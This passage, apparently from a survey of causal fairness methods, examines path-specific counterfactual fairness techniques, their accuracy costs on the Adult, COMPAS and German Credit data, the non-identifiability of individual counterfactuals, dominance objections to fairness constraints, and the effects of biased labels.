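### Accuracy on the Adult data

Chiappa tested the method by predicting whether people in the Adult census records earned more than $50,000, using 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. The unfair paths were the direct path from sex to income and every path that starts with the effect of sex on marital status. Effects of sex through education, occupation, type of employer and working hours counted as fair unless they also passed through marital status.

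| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 82.7% |
| Correction, β = 0 | 81.2% |
| Correction, β = 5,000 | about 78% |
| Correction, β = 10,000 | 73.4% |
| Constrained likelihood, odds ratio below 3.7 | 73.8% |
| Constrained likelihood, odds ratio below 3.6 | 73.8% |
| Constrained likelihood, odds ratio below 1.05 | 73.4% |

The unfair effect in the unconstrained model was an odds ratio of 3.64, so a limit of 3.7 changed essentially nothing. Constrained likelihood was still almost nine points less accurate than the uncorrected model. Tightening the limit to 1.05 lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points. Chiappa concludes that the loss comes from averaging over marital status, education and the work variables, and the figures support that. The models may also explain part of the difference, since constrained likelihood treated most relationships as linear while Chiappa's method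 used neural networks.

The 78 percent figure is harder to interpret. Chiappa calls it a fair accuracy because, at β = 5,000, histograms of the hidden values looked similar by eye for women and men. But Chiappa does not report how much unfair effect remained in the corrected predictions, whereas that effect was measured for constrained likelihood. About 76 percent of people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting this for everyone would be only about two points less accurate than the corrected model, and more accurate than any version of constrained likelihood in the table.

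An earlier version of the paper, which Chiappa wrote with Thomas Gillam, measures how similar the groups are. It introduced the penalty after 5,000 training steps. By step 8,000, the discrepancy in the hidden variable for marital status had fallen by about 99 percent, while accuracy had fallen only from 81.7 to 80.2 percent. By step 20,000, accuracy was 74.0 percent, which the paper likens to a "dummy classifier". Most of the measurable difference between the groups thus disappeared with little loss of accuracy, and further training mostly removed useful information.

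### A test with a planted bias, and the German Credit data

The same early version includes an experiment in which the right result was known. Chiappa and Gillam altered the records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants to favour men and disadvantage women, then used the method to remove the direct effect of sex. On the altered decisions, a predictor that used sex and department was 71.6 percent accurate, and one that used only the effect of department was 67.9 percent accurate. The corrected predictor was 67.1 percent accurate, close to the department-only predictor.

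The drop from 71.6 percent is a success, because the extra accuracy came from reproducing the planted discrimination. Likewise, if discrimination influenced the incomes recorded in the Adult data, a fair predictor should match them less well, so its accuracy on those records understates its quality. Even the right accuracy on the Berkeley test doesn't show that a predictor is fair, since it could still treat some applicants differently by sex.

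Chiappa also used the German Credit data, which classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The unfair paths were the direct path from sex and the paths from sex through savings, housing and checking-account status. Accuracy was 76.0 percent both without correction and for every value of β.

The test set had only 300 cases, so the 76.0 percent accuracy has a 95 percent margin of error of about five points either way. The test could easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy among applicants in general. The hidden values also differed little between women and men even without the penalty, which suggests there was not much to correct. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that lending predictions can be made fair without losing accuracy.

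### Giving the predictor only fair inputs

Loftus and colleagues would build fairness into the inputs instead of correcting the final prediction. The lender's inputs would be the applicant's income, the error term for neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood index the applicant would have in each group. For the applicant above, these are 46, 1.6, 60 and 45. The inputs do not show which of the two indices is the real one. If race changed along A → R, the real index would change from 45 to 60, but the inputs would stay the same, and so would the score.

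Any learning method can use these inputs, and neither group has to serve as the baseline. But a linear model trained on past scores still gives income more weight than the lender's own formula does, as in the previous section, and leaves a gap of −8.9 points instead of −7.2. This happens even though the model passes the individual test, since no applicant's score would change along an unfair path.

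*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) avoids this by correcting the past outcomes as well as the inputs. The lender trains its model on scores recalculated without the four-point penalty and with corrected neighbourhoods. The weights return to 0.6 and 0.3, and the gap returns to −7.2. The lender also corrects new applicants' inputs in the same way before the model scores them, which the data-repair method in the previous section did not do.

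### Matching people by rank

Plečko and Meinshausen assume that people would keep their rank, so their method does not need additive errors. If a woman has more education than 60 percent of women, the method assigns her the education level that exceeds that of 60 percent of men. For the next variable, such as salary, it takes her rank among women with her actual education and assigns her the salary at the same rank among men with her corrected education. Resolving variables keep their recorded values.

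The applicant with a neighbourhood index of 45 ranks above about 56 percent of group 1 members with the same income. The same rank in group 0 corresponds to an index of 60, as before. The two methods give different results when the spread of the index differs between groups. If the spread were twice as large in group 0, the same rank would correspond to an index of 61.6.

Plečko and Meinshausen applied this to the COMPAS records, with white defendants as the baseline. They print the results for five non-white men aged 30:

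| Prior offences, recorded | Prior offences, corrected |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 17 | 13 |
| 20 | 11 |

After correction, the man with 20 prior offences has fewer than the man with 17. He also had two juvenile felonies, which the method changed to zero before it corrected his adult record, so it compared him with different people. A defendant or judge could inspect and dispute such a table more easily than the hidden values of an autoencoder.

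Ranks work less well for variables with only a few values. Suppose 50 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1 have a degree. To equalize the groups, the method has to assign a degree to one in six of the group 1 members who lack one. Nothing in the records distinguishes these members, so the method chooses among them at random, and two applicants with identical records can get different scores. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that people might accept this if the randomness helps a disadvantaged group. They also describe a version that averages the predictions made with each group as the baseline.

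Even if the assumption about ranks is false, their method gives predictions the same distribution in both groups once the resolving variables are set to the same values. That guarantee still depends on the causal graph, which can be wrong. The usual graph for the Adult data implies that sex is independent of age and race, but in these records it is not. Plečko and Meinshausen attribute this to the way the sample was drawn, and they analysed a subsample to reduce the problem.

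### Limiting how many people an unfair path affects

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, try to protect individuals without working out anyone's error terms. They define the probability of individual unfairness as the share of people whose yes-or-no decision would differ:

P(Ŷ(0) ≠ Ŷ(1 along π, 0 along the rest))

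Nobody can calculate this share from data, because it depends on both decisions for the same person. But let p be the approval rate in the first situation and q the rate in the second. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the share is at most

2 × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Both rates can be estimated if the path-specific effect is identified. The method adds the expression in brackets to the training loss as a penalty.

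Chikahara and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the equations. Constrained likelihood brought the average unfair effect close to zero, but the effects on individuals still varied. Chiappa's method also left large differences between people, because the simulated errors were not simply added to the other terms. Chikahara and colleagues say Chiappa's method assumes they are, but its autoencoder is more flexible than that suggests, since its hidden variables can interact with sex. The new method brought every measure of unfairness close to zero.

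However, the limit forces the model to treat nearly everyone alike. Suppose a lender ignores race and everything race affects, and approves 68 percent of applicants in both situations. The true probability of individual unfairness is zero, but the limit is 87 percent. With equal approval rates, getting the limit below 10 percent requires approving fewer than 3 percent of applicants or more than 97 percent.

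The results on the Adult data are consistent with this:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 83.2% |
| Constrained likelihood | 81.2% |
| Limit on individual unfairness | 75.2% |
| Inputs on unfair paths removed | 74.7% |
| Chiappa's correction | 73.4% |

A model that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for everyone would be about 76 percent accurate and would satisfy the limit exactly. Much of the method's fairness on these data may therefore come from predicting incomes above $50,000 for very few people.

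Chikahara and colleagues implemented constrained likelihood with a neural network that used each person's own features, and it did far better than the 73.4 percent in Chiappa's experiment. This supports Chiappa's conclusion that the averaging, rather than the limit on the unfair effect, caused most of the earlier loss.

### The same data, different counterfactuals

The main weakness of individual correction is that different structural equations can fit the same data perfectly and still give the same person different counterfactuals. De Lara (2025) shows this in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* with a medical trial in which a patient's outcome is an average response to the dose plus a personal error. In one model, the error has the same sign at every dose. In the other, it changes sign when the dose passes 5. Both models predict the same distribution of outcomes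 at every dose because the errors follow a symmetric bell curve. But a patient who does unusually well on a low dose would do unusually well on a high dose in the first model and unusually badly in the second.

The same can happen with the lender's equation for neighbourhood. Compare

R = 40 − 15A + 0.4B + e_R

R = 40 − 15A + 0.4B + (1 − 2A)e_R

The second equation reverses the sign of the error for members of group 1. If the errors follow a symmetric bell curve, both equations produce identical records, and they would also produce identical results in an experiment that assigned race at random.

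Now take another applicant from group 1 who earns $46,000, but whose neighbourhood index is 63.4, or 20 points above the average for group 1 members with that income. The uncorrected score is 52.6. The corrected score depends on how the applicant's position in one group relates to their position in the other:

| Assumption | Corrected neighbourhood index | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant would keep their rank | 78.4 | 61.1 |
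| The positions are unrelated | 58.4 on average | 55.1 |
| The ranks are reversed | 38.4 | 49.1 |

If ranks are equal, the unfair paths lowered this applicant's score by 8.5 points, but if ranks are reversed, they raised it by 3.5 points. The average effect for group 1 is −8.5 in every row, so an auditor who reports only that average does not have to choose between these assumptions.

Chiappa's penalty cannot determine the sign of a symmetric hidden variable, because reversing the sign leaves the variable's distribution unchanged and the two groups equally similar. Two networks could therefore fit the records equally well but correct this applicant's score in opposite directions.

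De Lara points out that models with additive errors, despite looking general, always assume that people keep their rank, so an analyst who uses one makes this assumption without stating it. De Lara's alternative separates the parts of a model that experiments could usually test from the untestable part. The analyst first fixes the distribution of outcomes in each group and then chooses how people's positions in the two groups are related. The lender could recalculate every score under several assumptions about this relationship and flag the applicants whose result changes.

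Plečko and Meinshausen defend keeping ranks because it makes the smallest overall change to the data and preserves the order of people who are alike in other respects. They add that the unexplained part of someone's success may reflect traits that would have stayed the same, and that taking a high rank away from someone would be hard to justify. These are good reasons to prefer equal ranks to reversed ones as a convention, but they are weaker as evidence about a particular person. For example, the alumni network in an earlier section, which helped only members of group 0 find homes in prosperous neighbourhoods, would change people's ranks without reversing them all.

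Loftus and colleagues accept that structural equations are mostly untestable, but find them useful when the hidden variables have a definite meaning. If the lender says that e_R represents family wealth, researchers can later measure family wealth and check how it affects where members of each group live. They can't do this for a hidden variable constructed by an autoencoder. When experts disagree about the equations, Loftus and colleagues recommend training a predictor on several models at once.

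### When the choice matters

The ambiguity affects a model's predictions only if an unfair arrow leads into a mediator. If the auditor objects to A → Y alone, the applicant keeps their recorded income and neighbourhood, and the corrected score is 56.6 under all three assumptions. A model for Berkeley admissions in which only the direct effect of sex is unfair also avoids the ambiguity. The counterfactual for a past committee decision can still be ambiguous, because chance events or unrecorded judgments may have contributed to the decision, and the counterfactual depends on what effect they would have had.

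Group data can still refute a claim that a set of decisions was fair to every individual. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, within the class of models they consider, path-specific counterfactual fairness at Berkeley implies the same inequalities as the absence of a direct effect of sex. Admissions figures that violated these inequalities would therefore show that the process failed the individual criterion. The 1973 figures did not violate them.

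Work from 2025 and 2026 states these assumptions more explicitly but still depends on them. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that many methods with individual guarantees assume either a trusted causal structure or access to all the features. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) uses the three steps to examine individual cases of possible discrimination, and allows any method that generates reliable counterfactuals. For the applicant with an index of 63.4, a complaint about the effect of race on their neighbourhood would succeed if people keep their ranks but fail if the ranks are reversed, and no one can tell from the lender's records which is true.

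## What blocking a path costs, and who bears the cost

A lender that blocks a path gives up whatever that path contributed to its predictions. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure this separately for each path using the path-specific excess loss, the increase in a model's prediction error from blocking one more path.

### The price of each path

Let Ŷ^S be the most accurate predictor that blocks every path in the set S. Enlarging the set to S′ costs

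PSEL(S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ^S′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ^S, Y)]

where L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. As in fair tuning, the predictor must also carry the same effect along the allowed paths as the real outcome does. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, show that under this requirement, blocking every path leads to demographic parity. Allowing every path leads to predictive parity, where people with the same prediction have the same average outcome whatever their group.

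A simplified version of the lender with known equations shows how the costs add up. Leave out neighbourhood, so that the score is 10 − 4A + 0.6B plus an error term and income is 50 − 10A plus an error term with a standard deviation of 10. The groups are equal in size. The gap is −10 points, of which −4 is direct and −6 comes through income. For linear formulas, the increases in squared error are:

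| Order of blocking | Direct path | Path through income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path first | 4 | 57 | 61 |
| Income first | 16 | 45 | 61 |
| Average | 10 | 51 | 61 |

If the lender blocks the direct path first, predictions become two points too low for group 0 and two points too high for group 1, which adds 2² = 4 to the squared error. If the lender has already blocked income, each group's average prediction is off by three points. Blocking the direct path then increases that gap to five points, so the squared error rises by 25 − 9 = 16.

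Plečko and Bareinboim average the loss in utility over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint total. They then divide the reduction in the gap by this average loss to get the causal fairness/utility ratio. Here the ratio is 4/10 = 0.4 for the direct path and 6/51 = 0.12 for income, so removing a point of the gap loses much less utility along the direct path.

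The cost also depends on how the path is blocked. Of the 51 points for income, 36 come from ignoring income differences between members of the same group. A lender that instead compared each applicant's income with their own group's average would remove the whole gap at a total cost of 25 rather than 61. Plečko and Bareinboim's constraints rule out this method because it creates a direct effect of +6 to cancel the −6 through income. The method also requires knowing each applicant's race.

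### Costs on real data, and business necessity

The results for two of the datasets that Plečko and Bareinboim analysed are in comparable units. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended or defaulted above a randomly chosen person who did not.

| Data and attribute | Source of the gap | Accuracy lost (points) | Gap removed (points) | Approximate ratio |
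|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Offence history and charge | 12 | 5 | 0.4 |
| COMPAS, race | Age and gender, as confounders | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Credit card default, gender | Education, marital status, employment and finances | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

On the COMPAS data, removing the direct effect of race barely reduced accuracy. On the credit data, neither the direct effect nor confounding differed clearly from zero, so blocking them caused no detectable loss of accuracy. In US census data on salaries, removing the direct effect of gender gave the largest gain in fairness relative to the accuracy lost. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, although the credit results show that the tension disappears when a path carries almost no effect.

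A good ratio doesn't make a path unfair. On the COMPAS data, apart from blocking the negligible direct effect, stopping age and gender from contributing to the racial gap loses the least predictive performance per point removed. But someone might accept age as a predictor and object to the use of prior offences. The ratio is useful after people have decided which paths they object to, because it shows how much performance they would lose by blocking each one.

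The excess loss from blocking a path could inform a business-necessity argument. A lender defending the paths through education and finances could report that blocking them would lower accuracy by five points and narrow the gap by 1.5 points. A plaintiff could use a small excess loss to argue that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender nearly as well. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the European Court of Justice has accepted a loss of accuracy as part of a justification in some cases.

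To defend its use of postcode in particular, the lender would need to measure separately how much blocking the path through each mediator increases error. The method allows this, but ten paths would require up to 1,024 predictors. The lender would also have to explain why its measure of error reflects a real business need, since losing ranking accuracy may barely affect its profits.

### A policy that every stakeholder would prefer

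Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise a stronger objection than the loss of accuracy. They consider a college that can admit half its applicants. Each stakeholder values admitting an applicant with record x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × 1[target group]

where the target group is underrepresented and λ, which is zero or more, is the weight on diversity. Stakeholders can disagree about λ, but they must agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. A policy is strongly dominated if another policy within the same budget is better for every stakeholder.

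For stakeholders like these, any policy without a cut-off in each group is dominated. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to adjust, and its budget links them. Two cut-offs usually can't satisfy a fairness condition that must hold separately for several kinds of applicant. Even if they happened to satisfy it, they would stop doing so after a slight change in the population.

The theorem for path-specific fairness makes this precise. For the theorem to apply, the fairness test must compare people within a finite number of categories, at least two of which include members of every group. Applicants' values must vary continuously, and so must the combination of values that the same person would have under each race. Under these conditions, every policy that passes the test is strongly dominated for "almost every" population, with exceptions that are negligible in a mathematical sense.

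Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the result with 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them in the target group. Race (A) affects educational opportunities (E), which affect both preparation (M) and a test score (T). The committee sees only race and the score when it makes its decision (D). The path A → E → T → D is unfair because it may reflect test coaching or cultural bias, while the effect through preparation is fair.

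With λ at 1/4, the best policy that passed their test was a lottery giving everyone a 50 percent chance of admission. It would admit about 16,667 members of the target group. Taking the top half of each group by test score would admit just as many and produce more graduates. The college could then admit more members of the target group, giving up a few of those extra graduates, and still have more of both than under the lottery.

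### Why the test leads to a lottery

The fairness test requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over the records they might have had if they were of a different race. For the applicants with the highest chance, no record can have a higher chance to offset a lower one, so every record they might have had in the other group must have the same chance as theirs. If any score in one group could correspond to any score in the other, all applicants must therefore have the same chance. If the records also included a characteristic that race does not affect, such as age, the test would allow admission to depend on age but still not on test score.

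This argument blocks more than the path through the test. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' worked example, the committee's rule uses the applicant's actual race, because the direct path A → D is allowed. Their proof changes the race in the rule as well, which blocks the direct path too. The result depends on which paths the college blocks:

| Blocked paths | Rules that pass | Are they dominated in this example? |
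|---|---|---|
| A → D | Any rule based on the score alone | A common cut-off is not |
| A → E → T → D | A lottery within each group, possibly with different chances | Yes |
| Both | One lottery for everyone | Yes |
| Both, if race shifts every score by the same amount c | Includes cut-offs c points apart | Not necessarily |

Blocking only the direct path leaves the test score unchanged. An applicant's value under one race then determines their value under the other, so the theorem's continuity condition fails. In the simulation, members of the target group near the cut-off are slightly less likely to graduate than other applicants with the same score. A common cut-off is therefore the best policy for someone who puts a small positive weight on diversity, so no other policy dominates it.

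If the college blocked only the path through the test, the best policy at λ = 1/4 would admit the entire target group and a quarter of the other applicants at random. No policy could admit more of the target group, but this one is still dominated because choosing that quarter by test score would produce more graduates.

The last row resembles the lender whose neighbourhood index falls by 15 for everyone in group 1. That lender can pass the test by correcting for the 15 points. But if people's positions in the two groups were unrelated, the lender could pass only by using income alone. So the previous section's assumption about ranks determines whether a fair lender can use neighbourhood at all.

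The equal-chance result also requires comparing people with the same full record. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint is weaker because it applies only to the population average. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect policies that satisfy this weaker constraint to be dominated too, but their theorem requires at least two categories of people, so it does not cover a single population-wide average.

### Whose preferences count

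The stakeholders in the theorem are people with views about the make-up of the class, not applicants who want a place. An applicant with a low score has a 50 percent chance in the lottery and none under a cut-off, so may well prefer the lottery. Moving to the better policy benefits the college and the high scorers but removes that applicant's chance of a place.

The assumed preferences also leave out what happens to people the college rejects. In the simulation, admission raises the chance of graduating from 44 to 56 percent for a moderately prepared applicant, but only from 92 to 95 percent for a very well prepared one, who would probably graduate elsewhere if rejected. A stakeholder who wanted as many people as possible to graduate, whether from this college or another, could rank the moderately prepared applicant higher. That ranking differs from how the other stakeholders rank applicants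 within a group, so the theorem excludes it.

*Unfair Utility Functions* (2023) extends this criticism by arguing that the utility a decision-maker maximizes may itself be unfair. But it finds that path-specific fairness can favour policies that seem unfair, so the constraint is still open to criticism even if we reject the assumed utility.

One can also reply that fairness limits the acceptable reasons for a decision and is not a means to better outcomes. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats a morally objectionable causal path as grounds for a pro tanto claim of unfairness, which counts against a decision but can be outweighed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes following a constraint for its own sake from using it as a rule of thumb for good outcomes, and considers both defensible in principle. If the constraint is a rule of thumb, evidence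 that it harms a marginalized group is a reason to drop it.

The appeal to reasons is persuasive for the direct path, because a committee that marks someone down for being Black has acted on a bad reason regardless of the makeup of the admitted class. It is a weaker defence of the lottery. A committee that objects to cultural bias in a test has a reason to discount the biased part of the score, but the lottery also discards the score's information about preparation.

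*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) replies that counterfactual fairness restricts the information a predictor may use but does not specify what it should optimize. It adds that mediators can still help to infer a person's background factors, and that the usual definition is not enough for choosing actions. This defends the definition as a restriction on predictions, but Nilforoshan and colleagues' result would still hold for a college that applied it to admissions as they do.

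Other papers accept the objection and change the goal. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes judging decisions by their effects on people's lives, using a measure that many undominated policies can satisfy. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) studies how far the available actions can reduce disparities in outcomes, which does not require imagining a change of race. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) keeps fair treatment and fair outcomes as separate goals and estimates the set of policies that cannot be changed to improve one without worsening the other.

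### Following the effects through to decisions

In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi and colleagues search for the decision rule with the best expected outcome under path constraints. They first enforce limits like those for the child-abuse hotline by changing the models of the protected attribute and the mediators. They prove that these limits hold under any decision rule, even though the decision-maker does not control how outcomes arise.

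The guarantee applies only in the fair world that the changed models describe. The policy therefore has to either average over the attribute and the mediators, as constrained likelihood does, or replace them with simulated values. If race directly affects what happens to a child after a hotline call, a fair screening rule will not remove that effect in the real world.

Nabi and colleagues tested two ways of finding the best policy on 5,000 simulated records:

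| Policy | Expected outcome, Q-learning | Expected outcome, value search |
|---|---|---|
| Existing decisions | 4.82 | 4.82 |
| Best fair policy | 6.10 | 6.27 |
| Best unrestricted policy | 7.22 | 7.62 |

The fair policies achieved a little over half the improvement of the unrestricted ones. That is a gain over the present system but a loss relative to the best possible one.

They also applied Q-learning to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS records, treating a high score as a decision to detain. They valued detention at −1, releasing someone who did not reoffend at +1, and releasing someone who did at −θ. These values make detention the better choice when the risk of reoffending exceeds 2/(θ + 1), which is 67 percent if θ is 2 and 50 percent if θ is 3. When θ was between 2 and 3, both the fair and the unrestricted policy detained fewer people than the existing decisions did. When θ was above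 3, both detained more. The choice of θ therefore affected how many people were detained under both policies. For most values of θ, the fair policy had a smaller racial gap than the unrestricted one, but a gap remained because the fair policy allowed the effect through prior convictions.

### How a cut-off can amplify a small effect

Turning a score into a yes-or-no decision can undo a constraint on the score. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a company that hired 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men. A model that predicts these rates and recommends anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50 percent will recommend every man and no women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

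They call the difference between the decision and the score the margin complement, and divide it among the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Take the approval table used earlier to compare estimators, and treat its approval rates as predictions:

| | Direct effect | Effect through income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of approval | −8.5 | −7 | −15.5 |
| Approve at 50% or above | 0 | −20 | −20 |
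| Approve at 75% or above | −70 | 0 | −70 |

With a cut-off of 50 percent, the lender approves high earners from both groups and nobody else, so the direct effect falls to zero and the effect through income nearly triples. With a cut-off of 75 percent, it approves only the high earners in group 0. A cut-off can bring back a direct effect even when Nabi and Benkeser's formula has corrected the predictions to have none on average. The corrected predictions are 76.1 percent for high earners in group 0 and 75.5 percent for those in group 1, so a cut-off of 76 percent produces a direct effect of −70 points.

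Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of business necessity. Under the weak version, a decision may reflect an allowed path's effect on the real outcome, but the cut-off may not amplify that effect. Under the strong version, the cut-off may amplify it. They suggest that regulators specify which version applies.

They applied the breakdown to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using a model to select the higher-risk half of patients for closer monitoring. The direct effect made Black patients less likely than white patients to be selected, and the cut-off increased that effect. The indirect and spurious effects were in the opposite direction. The cut-off's contribution to the direct effect was large for only a small minority of patients, so an average would give little idea of who was disadvantaged.

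This matters for the dominance objection because the policies that Nilforoshan and colleagues' stakeholders prefer all use cut-offs. Someone who accepts that income affects lending but objects to tripling its effect has a preference about the relation between groups. The theorem's utilities cannot represent this preference because they assign a value to each applicant separately.

### When the labels are biased

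Excess loss is measured against recorded outcomes, so a predictor that doesn't reproduce discrimination can appear less accurate, as with the altered Berkeley records. In the simplified lending example, suppose the four-point penalty for group 1 was a mistake. Blocking the direct path raises the squared error by 4 when it is measured against the recorded scores, but lowers the excess error from 8 to 4 when it is measured against scores without the penalty. The remaining error is the same two points for every applicant, so it doesn't affect how they rank.

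*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a false one for this reason. *ABCFair* (2024) tested the idea on school-performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, they lost accuracy when tested on biased labels but gained accuracy when tested on unbiased ones. The methods that had the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels.

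Biased labels can also hide a disparity. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted the labels of face images, so the true performance gap between groups was known. When corruption rose from 50 to 75 percent, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. A developer relying on the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

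Blocking a path still makes predictions less accurate when the path carries real information. If income affects whether people repay, a lender that ignores it will misjudge some loans even with perfect records. The lender may pass the cost on through higher interest rates, and borrowers who could not afford their loans may be harmed by defaulting. To measure the true cost, an auditor needs outcomes that the old decisions did not distort, such as repayment by a random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally have refused.
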